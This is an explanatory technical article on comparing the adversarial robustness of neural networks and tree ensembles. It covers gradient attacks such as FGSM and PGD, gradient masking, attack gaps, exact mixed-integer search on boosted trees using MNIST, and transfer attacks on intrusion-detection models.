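# Comparing the adversarial robustness of classifiers when gradient attacks work only on differentiable models

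## Why the same attack does not test every classifier equally

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier assigns it the wrong label. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Christian Szegedy and colleagues changed a neural network's prediction on an image by altering the pixels too little for a person to notice. Images altered to fool one network also tended to fool others, even networks with a different number of layers or different training data. Later work found the same weakness in other kinds of classifier. The weakness matters most where someone has a reason to exploit it, as with spam filters and malware detectors.

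Researchers report how much accuracy a classifier keeps under attack, and many studies rank classifiers by that figure. Such rankings are difficult when they compare neural networks with decision trees, because the strongest common attacks follow the gradient of the model's loss, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the model's error fastest. A decision tree has no gradient to follow, so an attack that tests a neural network severely may barely test a decision tree, even with the same settings.

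### Budgets, accuracies and distances

Without a limit on the changes, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an attack may make to an input, measured in a stated norm and on a stated feature scale. The usual norm is ℓ∞, the largest change to any single feature; ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, sets ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞ for the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, so no colour value may change by more than about 3% of its range. On network-traffic data, where researchers often rescale each feature to a standard deviation of one, a budget of 0.3 means 0.3 standard deviations, which is not comparable to the 8/255 used for images.

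True robust accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs that no perturbation within the budget can cause the model to misclassify. For a classifier $f$, an input $x$ counts towards it only if $f(x+\delta)$ equals the correct label for every $\delta$ with $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$. The budget includes the perturbation of size zero, so true robust accuracy never exceeds clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered inputs. A related quantity belongs to a single input rather than to a test set. The minimal adversarial distance is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the model's decision:

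$$r^*(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq f(x).$$

True robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose minimal adversarial distance is larger than ε.

Both quantities are hard to compute. Croce and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for neural networks with a single layer, so no known method stays manageable as the problem grows. Finding the minimal distance for tree ensembles is about as hard, according to *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020). Exact search, an optimisation that finds the minimal distance or proves that no adversarial example lies within the budget, works on some models but takes too long on others.

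Most studies report measured robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a particular attack. A successful attack proves that the input was not robust, but a failed attack proves very little, since a better one might have succeeded. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Certificates, which are proofs that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's decision, provide a lower bound. The attack gap is measured robust accuracy minus true robust accuracy, or the share of inputs that the attack failed to break even though a successful perturbation exists within the budget.

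### FGSM and PGD

Two gradient attacks account for a large part of the literature. Let $L(x,y)$ be the model's loss on input $x$ with correct label $y$, a number that grows as the output moves away from $y$. Its gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, lists how fast the loss rises as each feature rises. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

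$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(x,y)\right).$$

The attack moves every feature with a non-zero slope by the full ε, upwards if that raises the loss and downwards if not. Near $x$ the loss is approximately linear, so if the slope in feature $j$ is $g_j$, the attack maximises $\sum_j g_j\delta_j$ while keeping each $|\delta_j|$ at or below ε. The sum is largest when each $\delta_j$ is ε times the sign of $g_j$.

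Logistic regression's score is a weighted sum of the features, so a straight-line approximation of the score is exact. FGSM therefore finds the most damaging perturbation in the budget, and the attack gap is zero. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on images that FGSM had altered with ε = 0.25. A deep network's loss curves, so the slope at $x$ may poorly predict the loss at the edge of the budget, and one long step can miss the most damaging perturbation.

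Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short steps and recalculates the gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t,y)\right)\right).$$

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π returns the point to the nearest place inside the budget whenever a step carries it outside. FGSM has one setting, ε. PGD adds the step size, the number of steps and the starting point, which may be $x$ itself or a random point within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They took this as evidence that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence comes from neural networks on two image datasets, with PGD run until the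 loss levelled off.

With other settings, PGD can be weaker than FGSM, the single-step attack it is meant to improve on. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, attacked a small neural network on the intrusion-detection dataset UNSW-NB15 and averaged its accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.30, so a lower average means a stronger attack. FGSM brought the average to 0.713. Ten steps of PGD brought it to 0.761 with a step size α of 0.01, 0.724 with α = 0.02, and 0.679 with α = 0.05. The two smaller step sizes probably did worse because they could not use the larger budgets in full. Ten steps of 0.01 move a feature by at most 0.10, and ten steps of 0.02 by at most 0.20, while ten steps of 0.05 can reach the edge of every budget. Rajhans and Khawarev instead blame the projection, which they say clips the steps when the budget is small. But at a small budget such as 0.033,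 four steps of 0.01 are enough to reach the edge, and clipping does no harm.

Mistakes of this kind are common. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a methodological guide, warns that an attack's settings can change its success rate by an order of magnitude. It recommends doubling the number of steps and checking whether the attack succeeds more often. If it does, the first run was too short.

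### Models without a useful gradient

Neither attack works on a decision tree, whatever the step size. A tree passes an input through a series of tests, each checking whether one feature is at or below a threshold, until it reaches a leaf that holds an output value. A tree ensemble combines many trees. A random forest averages their outputs, while gradient boosting, as in the widely used library XGBoost, adds them. As Zhang and colleagues describe, each leaf corresponds to a box in the input space, and where boxes from all the trees overlap, every tree returns a fixed value, so the ensemble's output is constant there.

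Where a tree's output is constant, the loss is constant too, so its gradient is zero. The output can change only at thresholds, and where it jumps the gradient is undefined. Thresholds take up no volume in the input space, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Calzavara, Lucchese and Tolomei (2019) describe the decision function as "either flat or discontinuous everywhere" in *Adversarial Training of Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*.

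For a tree ensemble, the gradient in both formulas is zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns $x$ unchanged, as does PGD started at $x$, regardless of the number of steps. PGD with a random start moves to a random point within the budget and stays there, so it tests only one random perturbation per input. For FGSM and for PGD started at $x$, measured robust accuracy equals clean accuracy at every budget, which a reader could mistake for perfect robustness even though no attack has taken place. This is an extreme form of gradient masking, the condition in which zero or misleading gradients defeat gradient attacks although adversarial examples exist.

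Nearest-neighbour classifiers have the same property by definition. Such a model gives an input the label of the closest training example, or the majority label among the $k$ closest. A small movement of the input usually leaves the set of neighbours as it was, and the output with it; when a neighbour changes, the output can jump. (Variants that weight several neighbours by distance have scores that do vary smoothly within each region.)

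### An example with one feature

Suppose each input has a single feature, and two models both correctly classify the input $x = 0.50$ as class 0. The first model is a tree with one split, which outputs class 0 up to 0.52 and class 1 above it. The second is a logistic model that gives class 1 the probability $p(x) = 1/(1+e^{-20(x-0.55)})$, so its decision changes at 0.55. The minimal adversarial distance is 0.02 for the tree (strictly, the change must be larger than 0.02) and 0.05 for the logistic model, so the tree is more fragile.

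FGSM with ε = 0.1 causes an error in the logistic model but not in the tree. The tree's loss is flat around 0.50, so the gradient is zero and the input stays at 0.50, where the tree is still right. The logistic model's loss is $-\log(1-p)$, with slope $20p$, which is about 5.4 at 0.50. Because the slope is positive, the attack moves the input to 0.60, where the model gives class 1 a probability of 0.73 and is wrong. The tree therefore looks more robust in this experiment, but the minimal distances give the opposite order.

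The error is different at other budgets. With ε = 0.1, both decision boundaries are within reach, so neither model is robust, but FGSM breaks only the logistic model and makes the tree look more robust. With ε = 0.03, the tree can be broken and the logistic model cannot. FGSM moves the logistic input only to 0.53 and breaks neither model, so the two look equally robust.

A few simple queries are enough to find the tree's weakness. At 0.60, 0.55, 0.525 and 0.5125, the tree outputs classes 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the boundary lies between 0.5125 and 0.525. The tree also misclassifies the point 0.60 that FGSM built against the logistic model.

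### How the attack gap enters a comparison

Write $M$ for a model's measured robust accuracy, $R$ for its true robust accuracy and $G$ for its attack gap, all at the same budget and on the same test inputs. By definition $M = R + G$. Subtracting the equation for model B from the equation for model A gives

$$M_A - M_B = (R_A - R_B) + (G_A - G_B).$$

The measured difference between two models equals their true difference plus the difference between their attack gaps (measured value minus true value). A study that treats the measured difference as the true one therefore has to give a reason to think the two gaps are nearly equal. In the one-feature example with ε = 0.1, both true values are 0, but the gap is 1 for the tree and 0 for the logistic model, so the measured difference of 1 comes entirely from the gaps.

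Measured accuracies alone constrain true robustness loosely. If A keeps 80% of inputs under attack and B keeps 50%, then $R_A$ may lie anywhere from 0 to 80% and $R_B$ anywhere from 0 to 50%, so the true difference may be anything from 80 points in A's favour to 50 in B's. Ranking the models does not require exact values, however. A is truly ahead whenever $G_A - G_B$ is below 30 points, and because $G_B$ cannot be negative, it is enough to show that the attack missed fewer than 30 points on A. Extra attack effort should therefore go to the model that appears more robust. In comparisons between trees and networks under gradient attacks, this will often be the tree, whose predictions the attack could not change.

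Running the same attack with the same hyperparameters on every model does not equalize the gap between measured and true robustness, because that gap depends on how well the attack suits the model. According to Carlini and colleagues, no attack is strongest on every model, because each makes assumptions about the model it runs on. FGSM assumes that the loss is close to linear over the whole perturbation budget. Logistic regression satisfies this assumption perfectly, a deep network satisfies it to some extent, and a tree violates it at the split thresholds, where its output can change.

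Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues arrived at the same quantity while studying defences for neural networks in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018). They define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as its true adversarial risk (the expected loss under the worst perturbation in the budget) minus its risk under that attack. When the loss counts errors, these risks are $1-R$ and $1-M$, so obscurity equals the attack gap, $M-R$.

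Uesato and colleagues found that the stronger attack can differ even between two neural networks. They compared two defences on CIFAR-10, with colour values from 0 to 255 and ε = 8. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean an image before a network classifies it, had kept 75% accuracy against the strongest attack in its original evaluation. A network trained on adversarial examples kept 47% against a gradient attack. They then attacked both with SPSA, a method that estimates slopes from the model's outputs at randomly displaced points. PixelDefend's accuracy fell to about 10%, but the other network kept 51%, so the gradient attack was the stronger test of that network.

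Gradient attacks usually overestimate the robustness of neural networks too, even where gradients work. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) used a gradient-free attack on networks of piecewise-linear units and found robust accuracies similar to those from PGD or significantly lower. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) re-examined 12 robust models using a gradient attack with an adjustable loss, optimiser and step schedule, and found smaller adversarial perturbations than earlier attacks had. Both papers improve on a test that basically works, whereas FGSM on a tree finds no adversarial examples.

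The main robustness benchmarks avoid the problem by excluding non-differentiable models. RobustBench admits only classifiers whose input gradients are generally non-zero. It argues that gradient-free attacks perform less well and that the alternatives are hard to standardise, but says it will lift the rule if a reliable standard test appears. *AttackBench* (2024), which ranks the attacks themselves, covers gradient attacks on image classifiers and leaves gradient-free ones to future work. These restrictions are reasonable for each benchmark's purpose, but they leave no established protocol for comparing XGBoost with a neural network.

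### What each kind of attack needs

Several families of attack work on trees, and they differ in the information they need from the model. Score-based attacks use the output scores, such as class probabilities. ZOO, one of the best known, changes a feature slightly and estimates a slope by dividing the change in loss by the change in the feature. On a tree, such a small change usually crosses no threshold, so the estimated slope is zero. An attack described as gradient-free can therefore still depend on the model having nonzero gradients. Square Attack instead tries random block-shaped changes and keeps those that raise the loss, without estimating a slope.

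Label-only attacks use only the predicted class. HopSkipJump, for example, finds the decision boundary by repeated halving, much as in the one-feature example, and samples points near it to choose its next step. Such attacks apply to any classifier but need many queries; Carlini and colleagues say that more than 100,000 is not abnormal for attacks without gradient access. The query budget, the number of times an attack may ask the model for an output, therefore matters as much as PGD's step size. Zhang and colleagues add that on tree ensembles these attacks easily get stuck at a poor solution because the boundary is jagged.

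A transfer attack computes adversarial examples on one model, the surrogate, and applies them to another. It can be used against any classifier, but its success depends on how similar the two models are, and a failure may only mean that the surrogate was a poor match. Finally, an attack on a tree ensemble can use the trees' thresholds and leaves directly. The attack by Zhang and colleagues starts from a misclassified point and moves it towards the original input by changing which leaf it reaches in one tree at a time.

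| Attack type | What it needs | Examples | Neural networks and logistic regression | Tree ensembles | Nearest-neighbour classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Derivative of the loss with respect to the input | FGSM, PGD | Yes | No | No, in the plain form |
| Score-based | Output scores | ZOO, SPSA, Square Attack | Yes | Yes, but slope estimates may be zero | Yes, with the same difficulty |
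| Label-only | Predicted class | HopSkipJump, Boundary Attack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transfer | A surrogate model | FGSM or PGD run on the surrogate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tree structure | Thresholds and leaf values | Leaf-by-leaf search, exact search | No | Yes | No |

A "yes" in the table means that the attack can run and may succeed, but the gap may still be large. Running several different attacks and counting an input as robust only if it survives them all, as Carlini and colleagues recommend, can shrink the gap; the combined gap can be no larger than the smallest individual one. But when the models differ in kind, a fixed set of attacks has the same weakness as a single fixed attack. AutoAttack, the standard test on RobustBench, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to break: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a gradient attack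 that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and Square Attack. All four can contribute against a network, but the first three have no useful gradients to follow in a tree ensemble, so the result there depends on Square Attack alone.

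## Handwritten digits: exact search for trees, gradient attacks for neural networks

In an early comparison of tree ensembles with other classifiers, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) tested the trees with the strongest possible attack but used a weaker one on the neural network. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, they developed a way to compute the exact minimal adversarial distance of boosted trees and random forests. They compared these distances with those of logistic regression, a small neural network and a support vector machine, and concluded that the tree ensembles were the most fragile. When they revised the paper in May 2016, after first posting it in September 2015, they still knew of only one other paper on attacking tree ensembles, which used a genetic algorithm to get malicious PDF files past a detector.

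### The task and the models

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, each a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels. Kantchelian and colleagues trained their models to tell a "2" from a "6", using 11,876 training images and 1,990 test images. They chose the task partly because each of the 784 features is a single pixel, with a value between 0 and 1, that an attacker can change independently of the rest.

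They measured minimal adversarial distance on 100 test images that every model classified correctly, so clean accuracy on these images is the same for every model and cannot affect the comparison. This requirement excluded fewer than 90 of the 1,990 test images, even if no two models misclassified the same image.

The study used the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. ℓ0 counts the changed pixels, however large each change is, and ℓ1 adds up the sizes of the changes. Turning one black pixel white has size 1 in all four norms, but adding 0.05 to every pixel has size 784 in ℓ0, 39.2 in ℓ1, 1.4 in ℓ2 and 0.05 in ℓ∞. A model can therefore be robust in one norm but not in another.

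| Model | Settings | Test error | How the distance was found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, L1 penalty | C = 0.5 | 1.5% | Exact search |
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | C = 0.2 | 1.5% | Exact search |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 1,000 trees, depth 4, η = 0.02 | 0.25% | Exact search |
| Random forest | 80 trees, depth up to 22 | 0.20% | Exact search |
| Max-of-linear model | 30 linear functions per class, C = 0.01 | 0.20% | Exact search |
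| Neural network | Hidden layers of 60, 60 and 30 tanh units | 0.25% | Best-effort attack |
| RBF-SVM | γ = 0.04, C = 1 | 0.25% | Best-effort attack |
| Hardened boosted trees | 1,000 trees, depth 6, η = 0.01 | 0.20% | Exact search, stopped after an hour |

In the table, C sets the strength of regularisation (a smaller C penalises large weights more), and η is the learning rate of boosting. The max-of-linear model, which the paper calls a convex polytope machine, gives each class the largest of 30 linear scores and picks the class with the higher result. The RBF-SVM, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, scores an image by its similarity to certain training images, and γ sets how fast that similarity falls with distance.

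Kantchelian and colleagues tuned all the settings on the test set to get the best possible model of each kind, so the error rates are somewhat optimistic. Apart from the two logistic models, the classifiers are almost equally accurate. On 1,990 images, an error rate of 0.20% is four errors and 0.25% is five.

### Writing a tree ensemble as a mixed-integer program

A tree ensemble's output depends only on which side of each threshold the input falls, so finding the nearest adversarial example means choosing among a finite, though enormous, number of combinations. Kantchelian and colleagues express this choice as a mixed-integer linear program, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers.

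Their example is a single tree with two features, $x_0$ and $x_1$. The root tests whether $x_0 < 2$. If so, the next split tests whether $x_0 < 1$, with leaf values −2 (yes) and 1 (no). If not, the next split tests whether $x_1 < 1$, with leaf values −1 (yes) and 2 (no). (The paper's caption gives the third leaf value as 1, but the constraints use −1.) The sign of the score determines the class. The original input is $x_0 = 0$, $x_1 = 3$, which reaches the first leaf and scores −2. The task is to find the nearest input with a score of at least 0.

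Each split gets a variable that is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not. These variables are $p_0$ for $x_0 < 2$, $p_1$ for $x_0 < 1$ and $p_2$ for $x_1 < 1$. Each leaf also gets a variable, $l_1$ to $l_4$, that is 1 if the input reaches that leaf. Trees that contain the same split share its variable.

**Consistency of the splits.** A number below 1 is also below 2, so $p_1 = 1$ requires $p_0 = 1$, which the constraint $p_1 \le p_0$ enforces. In a larger ensemble, the program sorts the thresholds on each feature from all the trees and requires $p_1 \le p_2 \le \dots \le p_K$.

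**Consistency of the leaves.** An input reaches exactly one leaf per tree, and that leaf has to agree with the splits above it:

$$l_1 + l_2 + l_3 + l_4 = 1, \qquad l_1 + l_2 = p_0, \qquad l_1 \le p_1 \le 1 - l_2, \qquad l_3 \le p_2 \le 1 - l_4.$$

If $l_2 = 1$, for example, the second constraint forces $p_0 = 1$ and the third forces $p_1 = 0$, so $x_0$ lies between 1 and 2. The leaf variables need not be declared as whole numbers, because these constraints force them to be whole numbers once the splits are fixed. The solver therefore branches only on the splits, which saves time.

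**Misclassification.** The ensemble's score is the sum of the values of the active leaves, so the requirement that the label change is also linear:

$$-2l_1 + l_2 - l_3 + 2l_4 \ge 0.$$

**Distance.** Between two neighbouring thresholds the output does not change, so the cheapest way to move a feature into another interval is to stop at its nearest edge. With $K$ thresholds, a feature's contribution to the distance can take only $K+1$ values, and a weighted sum of the split variables can reproduce them all. For the squared ℓ2 distance in the example, the objective is

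$$4 - 3p_0 - p_1 + 4p_2.$$

At the original input, $p_0 = p_1 = 1$ and $p_2 = 0$, so the objective is 0. Raising $x_0$ to 1 sets $p_1$ to 0 and increases the objective to 1. Raising it to 2 also sets $p_0$ to 0 and increases the objective to 4. Lowering $x_1$ from 3 to just under 1 adds another 4. The interval below a threshold does not include the threshold, so the program adds a margin of 0.0001 when a feature moves down. For ℓ0 the objective is $1 - p_1 + p_2$. The ℓ∞ version adds a variable $b$, requires every feature's change to be at most $b$, and minimises $b$.

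Two leaves satisfy the misclassification constraint. The leaf with value 1 is at a squared distance of 1, and the leaf with value 2 is at a squared distance of 4. The nearest adversarial example is therefore $x_0 = 1$, $x_1 = 3$, and the minimal ℓ2 distance is 1.

For a single tree, checking every leaf this way would be enough, but in an ensemble the trees interact. Suppose a second tree outputs −2 if $x_0 < 1.5$ and 3 otherwise. The point $x_0 = 1$ now scores 1 − 2 = −1, so it no longer changes the label, and the nearest adversarial example moves to $x_0 = 1.5$, at a squared distance of 2.25. The new split variable, $q$, must satisfy $p_1 \le q \le p_0$. Without that constraint, the solver could set $p_1 = 1$ and $q = 0$, which would put $x_0$ below 1 in the first tree and at or above 1.5 in the second. No input can meet both conditions, but the combination would score −2 + 3 = 1 at an apparent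 squared distance of 1.25.

The same format can express rules about which inputs are valid. If $K$ yes-or-no features encode a category, exactly one of them must be 1, and a single linear equation enforces this. MNIST needs no such rule, but tabular data often does. One example is network traffic data, on which researchers used exact search again in 2026.

### Why exact search can take so long

Kantchelian and colleagues prove that finding the nearest adversarial example for a tree ensemble is NP-hard by reducing 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, to it. A 3-SAT problem consists of clauses such as "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. They turn any such problem into a tree ensemble in which feature $i$ stands for variable $i$, with values above 0.5 meaning true, and each clause becomes one tree. In the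 tree for the clause above, only the path where $a$ is false, $b$ is true and $c$ is false makes the clause false. With $m$ clauses, that path's leaf holds $-m$ and every other leaf in the tree holds 1.

If an input satisfies all the clauses, every tree outputs 1 and the total is $m$. If it violates any clause, the total is at most $-m + (m-1) = -1$. So some input gets a positive score exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. A fast method for finding such an input for any ensemble would solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

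The proof concerns the worst case and does not use distance. For the ensembles in the study, finding some input of the other class is easy, since any correctly classified image of the other digit will do. The hard part is finding the nearest one. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that ensembles from ordinary training may be much easier to search than those in the proof. Their boosted model has 1,000 trees of depth 4, so the program has at most 15,000 split variables and 16,000 leaf variables, and a commercial solver, Gurobi, found the minimal distances.

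Such solvers use branch and bound. They first let the split variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy to solve and gives a lower bound on the distance. They then create two branches by fixing a split variable at 0 in one and 1 in the other, solve both, and discard any branch whose lower bound is above the best distance found so far. When no branches remain, the best solution is provably the nearest adversarial example. A solver that stops early still has a valid adversarial example, but its distance is only an upper bound on the minimum.

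### Comparing an exact distance with an upper bound

The boosted trees and the random forest had the smallest distances in all four norms, and tiny ℓ1 or ℓ2 changes could fool them. Kantchelian and colleagues called tree ensembles "consistently the most brittle models across the board". The RBF-SVM appeared hardest to fool. The neural network and the max-of-linear model had very similar results, and logistic regression was clearly more fragile with an L1 penalty than with an L2 penalty.

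But this conclusion combines exact distances with upper bounds. The exact search gives the minimal distance for the trees, the logistic models and the max-of-linear model. The neural network and the RBF-SVM are curved functions that do not reduce readily to a mixed-integer program, so Kantchelian and colleagues attacked them with projected gradient descent in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. In ℓ0 they changed one pixel at a time, trying a grid of values at each step. These attacks may miss a closer adversarial example, so the distances they find are upper bounds on the minimal distance. The paper's charts use different shades for exact and best-effort results, but the summary of the ranking does not distinguish them.

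Let $r_T$ be the exact distance for a tree ensemble on some image, $r_N$ the unknown minimal distance for the network, and $u_N$ the distance at which the attack on the network succeeded. Then

$$u_N - r_T = (r_N - r_T) + (u_N - r_N).$$

The last term is the amount by which the attack overshot. It cannot be negative, and it is the equivalent of the attack gap for distances. A best-effort attack can therefore prove that the network is less robust than the trees on an image, but not that it is more robust. Suppose that $r_T$ is 0.5 and $u_N$ is 2.0. The network looks four times as robust as the trees, but its true distance could be anything up to 2.0, including 0.3. If the attack had instead succeeded at 0.4, it would have proved the network less robust on that image.

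The ranking of the trees against the logistic models and the max-of-linear model therefore holds for these trained models and these 100 images. This is striking because the logistic models made about six times as many errors as the boosted trees on clean images, yet took larger perturbations to fool. The result also bears on Goodfellow and colleagues' proposal that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly near each input. Tree ensembles are highly nonlinear, yet they were more fragile than exactly linear models. The experiment does not prove Kantchelian and colleagues' stronger claim that boosted trees are more susceptible than neural networks.

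The claim may still be true. The max-of-linear model is equivalent to a shallow neural network with two "maxout" units, each of which outputs the largest of several linear functions, so the trees did lose to one simple kind of network in an exact comparison. The tanh network was also small and smooth, which usually makes gradient attacks effective, and the trees' ℓ1 and ℓ2 distances were so small that the order would be wrong only if the attack had greatly overestimated the network's distances. However, the paper does not report the gradient attack's step size, number of steps or number of restarts, so readers cannot judge how thorough the search was. The ℓ0 attack is even less convincing because it picks the best single pixel at each step and can miss a small group of pixels that works only in combination.

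The evidence that the RBF-SVM is the most robust model is weaker than the evidence that the trees are the least robust, because the SVM's large distances may only mean that the attack suited it poorly. Kantchelian and colleagues note that the result agrees with Goodfellow and colleagues' findings, but they call the SVM only "apparently" the hardest to evade.

Certificates for the network and the SVM would have made the ranking firmer by giving lower bounds on their distances. If the network's lower bound exceeded the trees' exact distance, that would show the network was more robust, even without its exact distance. Another option was to replace the tanh units with piecewise-linear ones and write the network as a mixed-integer program, like the max-of-linear model, although the solver might have been slow on three hidden layers.

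### Why the trees were fragile on this task

Even the exact comparisons come from one pair of digits, which was the main concern of the referees who reviewed *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* for the International Conference on Machine Learning. One referee suggested that boosted trees were fragile because they rely on only a few of the 784 pixels, so changing a heavily used pixel moves the score a long way. The same referee thought the RBF-SVM might be robust because it spreads its weight more evenly over the image, and asked whether trees would still be fragile on a dataset with few features, all of them in use.

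The two logistic models support this explanation. They had the same test error and their distances are both exact, yet the L1 model was clearly more fragile. An L1 penalty pushes most weights to zero and leaves large weights on a few pixels, while an L2 penalty spreads the weight over more pixels. Kantchelian and colleagues give the same reason for the difference.

Thresholds probably matter as well. A small change to a pixel has a correspondingly small effect in a linear model, but in a tree, a change of any size that crosses a threshold switches the output from one leaf value to another. An attacker can therefore make many tiny changes to pixels near thresholds, and their effects add up. This would explain why even trees that use many pixels could be fragile, but the study did not separate the effect of thresholds from that of relying on few pixels.

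### Hardening the trees against ℓ0 attacks

Kantchelian and colleagues also tried to make boosted trees more robust by training them on adversarial examples. Exact search is too slow to run on every training image in every round of boosting, so they developed a faster approximate attack for the ℓ0 norm. It repeatedly changes the pixel that moves the score furthest towards the wrong class. To find that pixel, it goes through each tree once, records which one-pixel change would send the image to each leaf, and adds up the effects of each change across all the trees. Testing every possible change separately would require running the whole ensemble thousands of times.

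Before each of 1,000 boosting rounds, the method altered up to 28 pixels in each of the 11,876 training images and added the altered images to the training set with their correct labels. Kantchelian and colleagues chose 28 because changing so few pixels cannot make a "2" look like a "6" to a person. Training used more than 11 million altered images in total. The researchers had to increase the depth of the trees from 4 to 6 to keep the error rate acceptable. The final model made four errors on the test set, compared with five for the original.

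The exact search on the hardened model was unfinished after a day on a six-core machine, and the solver was still opening new branches. The model's deeper trees probably slowed the search, since a tree of depth 6 can have 63 splits and a tree of depth 4 at most 15. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore gave the solver the approximate attack's result as a starting point, ran it for an hour and reported the best distance it had found. By that measure, the hardened trees were more robust in ℓ0 than even the RBF-SVM, but considerably more fragile in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ than the original boosted trees.

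The hardened model's loss of robustness in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ is better established than its gain in ℓ0. In the first three norms, its upper bounds lie below the original model's exact distances, so its true distances must be smaller too, and a longer search could only have made the loss larger. In ℓ0, its upper bound lies above the original's exact distance, so it is unclear how much of the improvement is real. The comparison with the RBF-SVM is between two upper bounds, so it doesn't establish which model is more robust. The long running time isn't evidence of robustness either, because a model can be hard to search and still have an adversarial example close by. The lower bound that the solver produces during branch and bound could have shown how much of the gain was certain.

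The trade-off likely comes from the training method. An ℓ0 budget allows a few pixels to change by any amount, so the model learned to tolerate large changes to a few pixels. Its training included no images in which many pixels had changed slightly, and the additional splits gave such changes more thresholds to cross. An ICML referee asked whether an objective that combined several distances would avoid the problem, a question the paper leaves open. In their discussion of related work, Kantchelian and colleagues call the hardened model the most robust in the benchmark, but this is true only of the ℓ0 results.

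### What later work changed

Later researchers built robustness into the way trees choose their splits. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) presents a training method for boosted trees and tests it with its own implementation of the mixed-integer search. *TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) proposes an algorithm that accounts for the attacker at every step of building a tree. It reports that, on three public datasets, the resulting ensembles were accurate and "nearly insensitive" to the attacks in its threat model.

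Researchers also developed faster searches for trees, such as the leaf-by-leaf method of Zhang and colleagues, and stronger gradient attacks for networks. The 2016 ranking therefore compares ordinary boosted trees and forests with a small tanh network, none of them trained to resist attack.

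## A random forest reported to fail under a gradient attack

Like the study of handwritten digits, a comparison on network traffic found a tree ensemble more fragile than neural networks, but this time by a wide margin. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) compared a random forest and two neural networks trained to recognise attacks on internet-connected devices. The forest was the most accurate on unaltered traffic, at 99.98%. Under FGSM with ε = 0.01, its accuracy fell to 26.8%, while one of the networks kept 95.5%. Raj and colleagues call this the "False Champion Problem" and recommend neural networks for intrusion detectors that attackers may try to evade.

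FGSM computed on the forest could not have caused this fall, because it would have returned every input unchanged. The paper's pseudocode lists FGSM and PGD as if they ran on each model in turn, but according to its methods section, the researchers computed the altered inputs on one of the neural networks and then gave them to the forest. This is a transfer attack, so the meaning of the 26.8% depends on what we can conclude from such an attack.

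### Making adversarial examples on one model for another

In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a surrogate model on data from the same task as the target. The attacker then runs a gradient attack such as FGSM on the surrogate and checks whether the target misclassifies the altered input. The attack doesn't use the target's gradient, so the target doesn't need to have one.

When the target is differentiable, a linear approximation gives the effect of an attack computed on a surrogate. Let $g_j$ be the slope of the target's loss in feature $j$, and $\hat g_j$ the slope of the surrogate's. The attack raises the target's loss by about $\varepsilon \sum_j g_j \, \mathrm{sgn}(\hat g_j)$. If all the signs agree, this equals $\varepsilon \sum_j |g_j|$, the increase FGSM would achieve with the target's own gradient, but if the signs are unrelated, the terms mostly cancel. Demontis, Melis and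 colleagues used a similar approximation in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) to identify three influences on transfer: the size of the target's gradients, how closely the surrogate's gradients align with them, and how much the surrogate's loss varies with its training data. Simpler surrogates usually worked better because their loss varied less.

For a tree, every $g_j$ is zero, so the approximation predicts no effect. A tree misclassifies a transferred input only if the input happens to cross the right thresholds, and the surrogate contains no information about where those thresholds are.

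### Transfer between five kinds of model

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, measured how often adversarial examples transfer between different kinds of model. They trained a deep neural network, multi-class logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, a single decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier to recognise all ten MNIST digits. They made adversarial examples on each model and tested them on the others, and on an ensemble that combined the five by vote.

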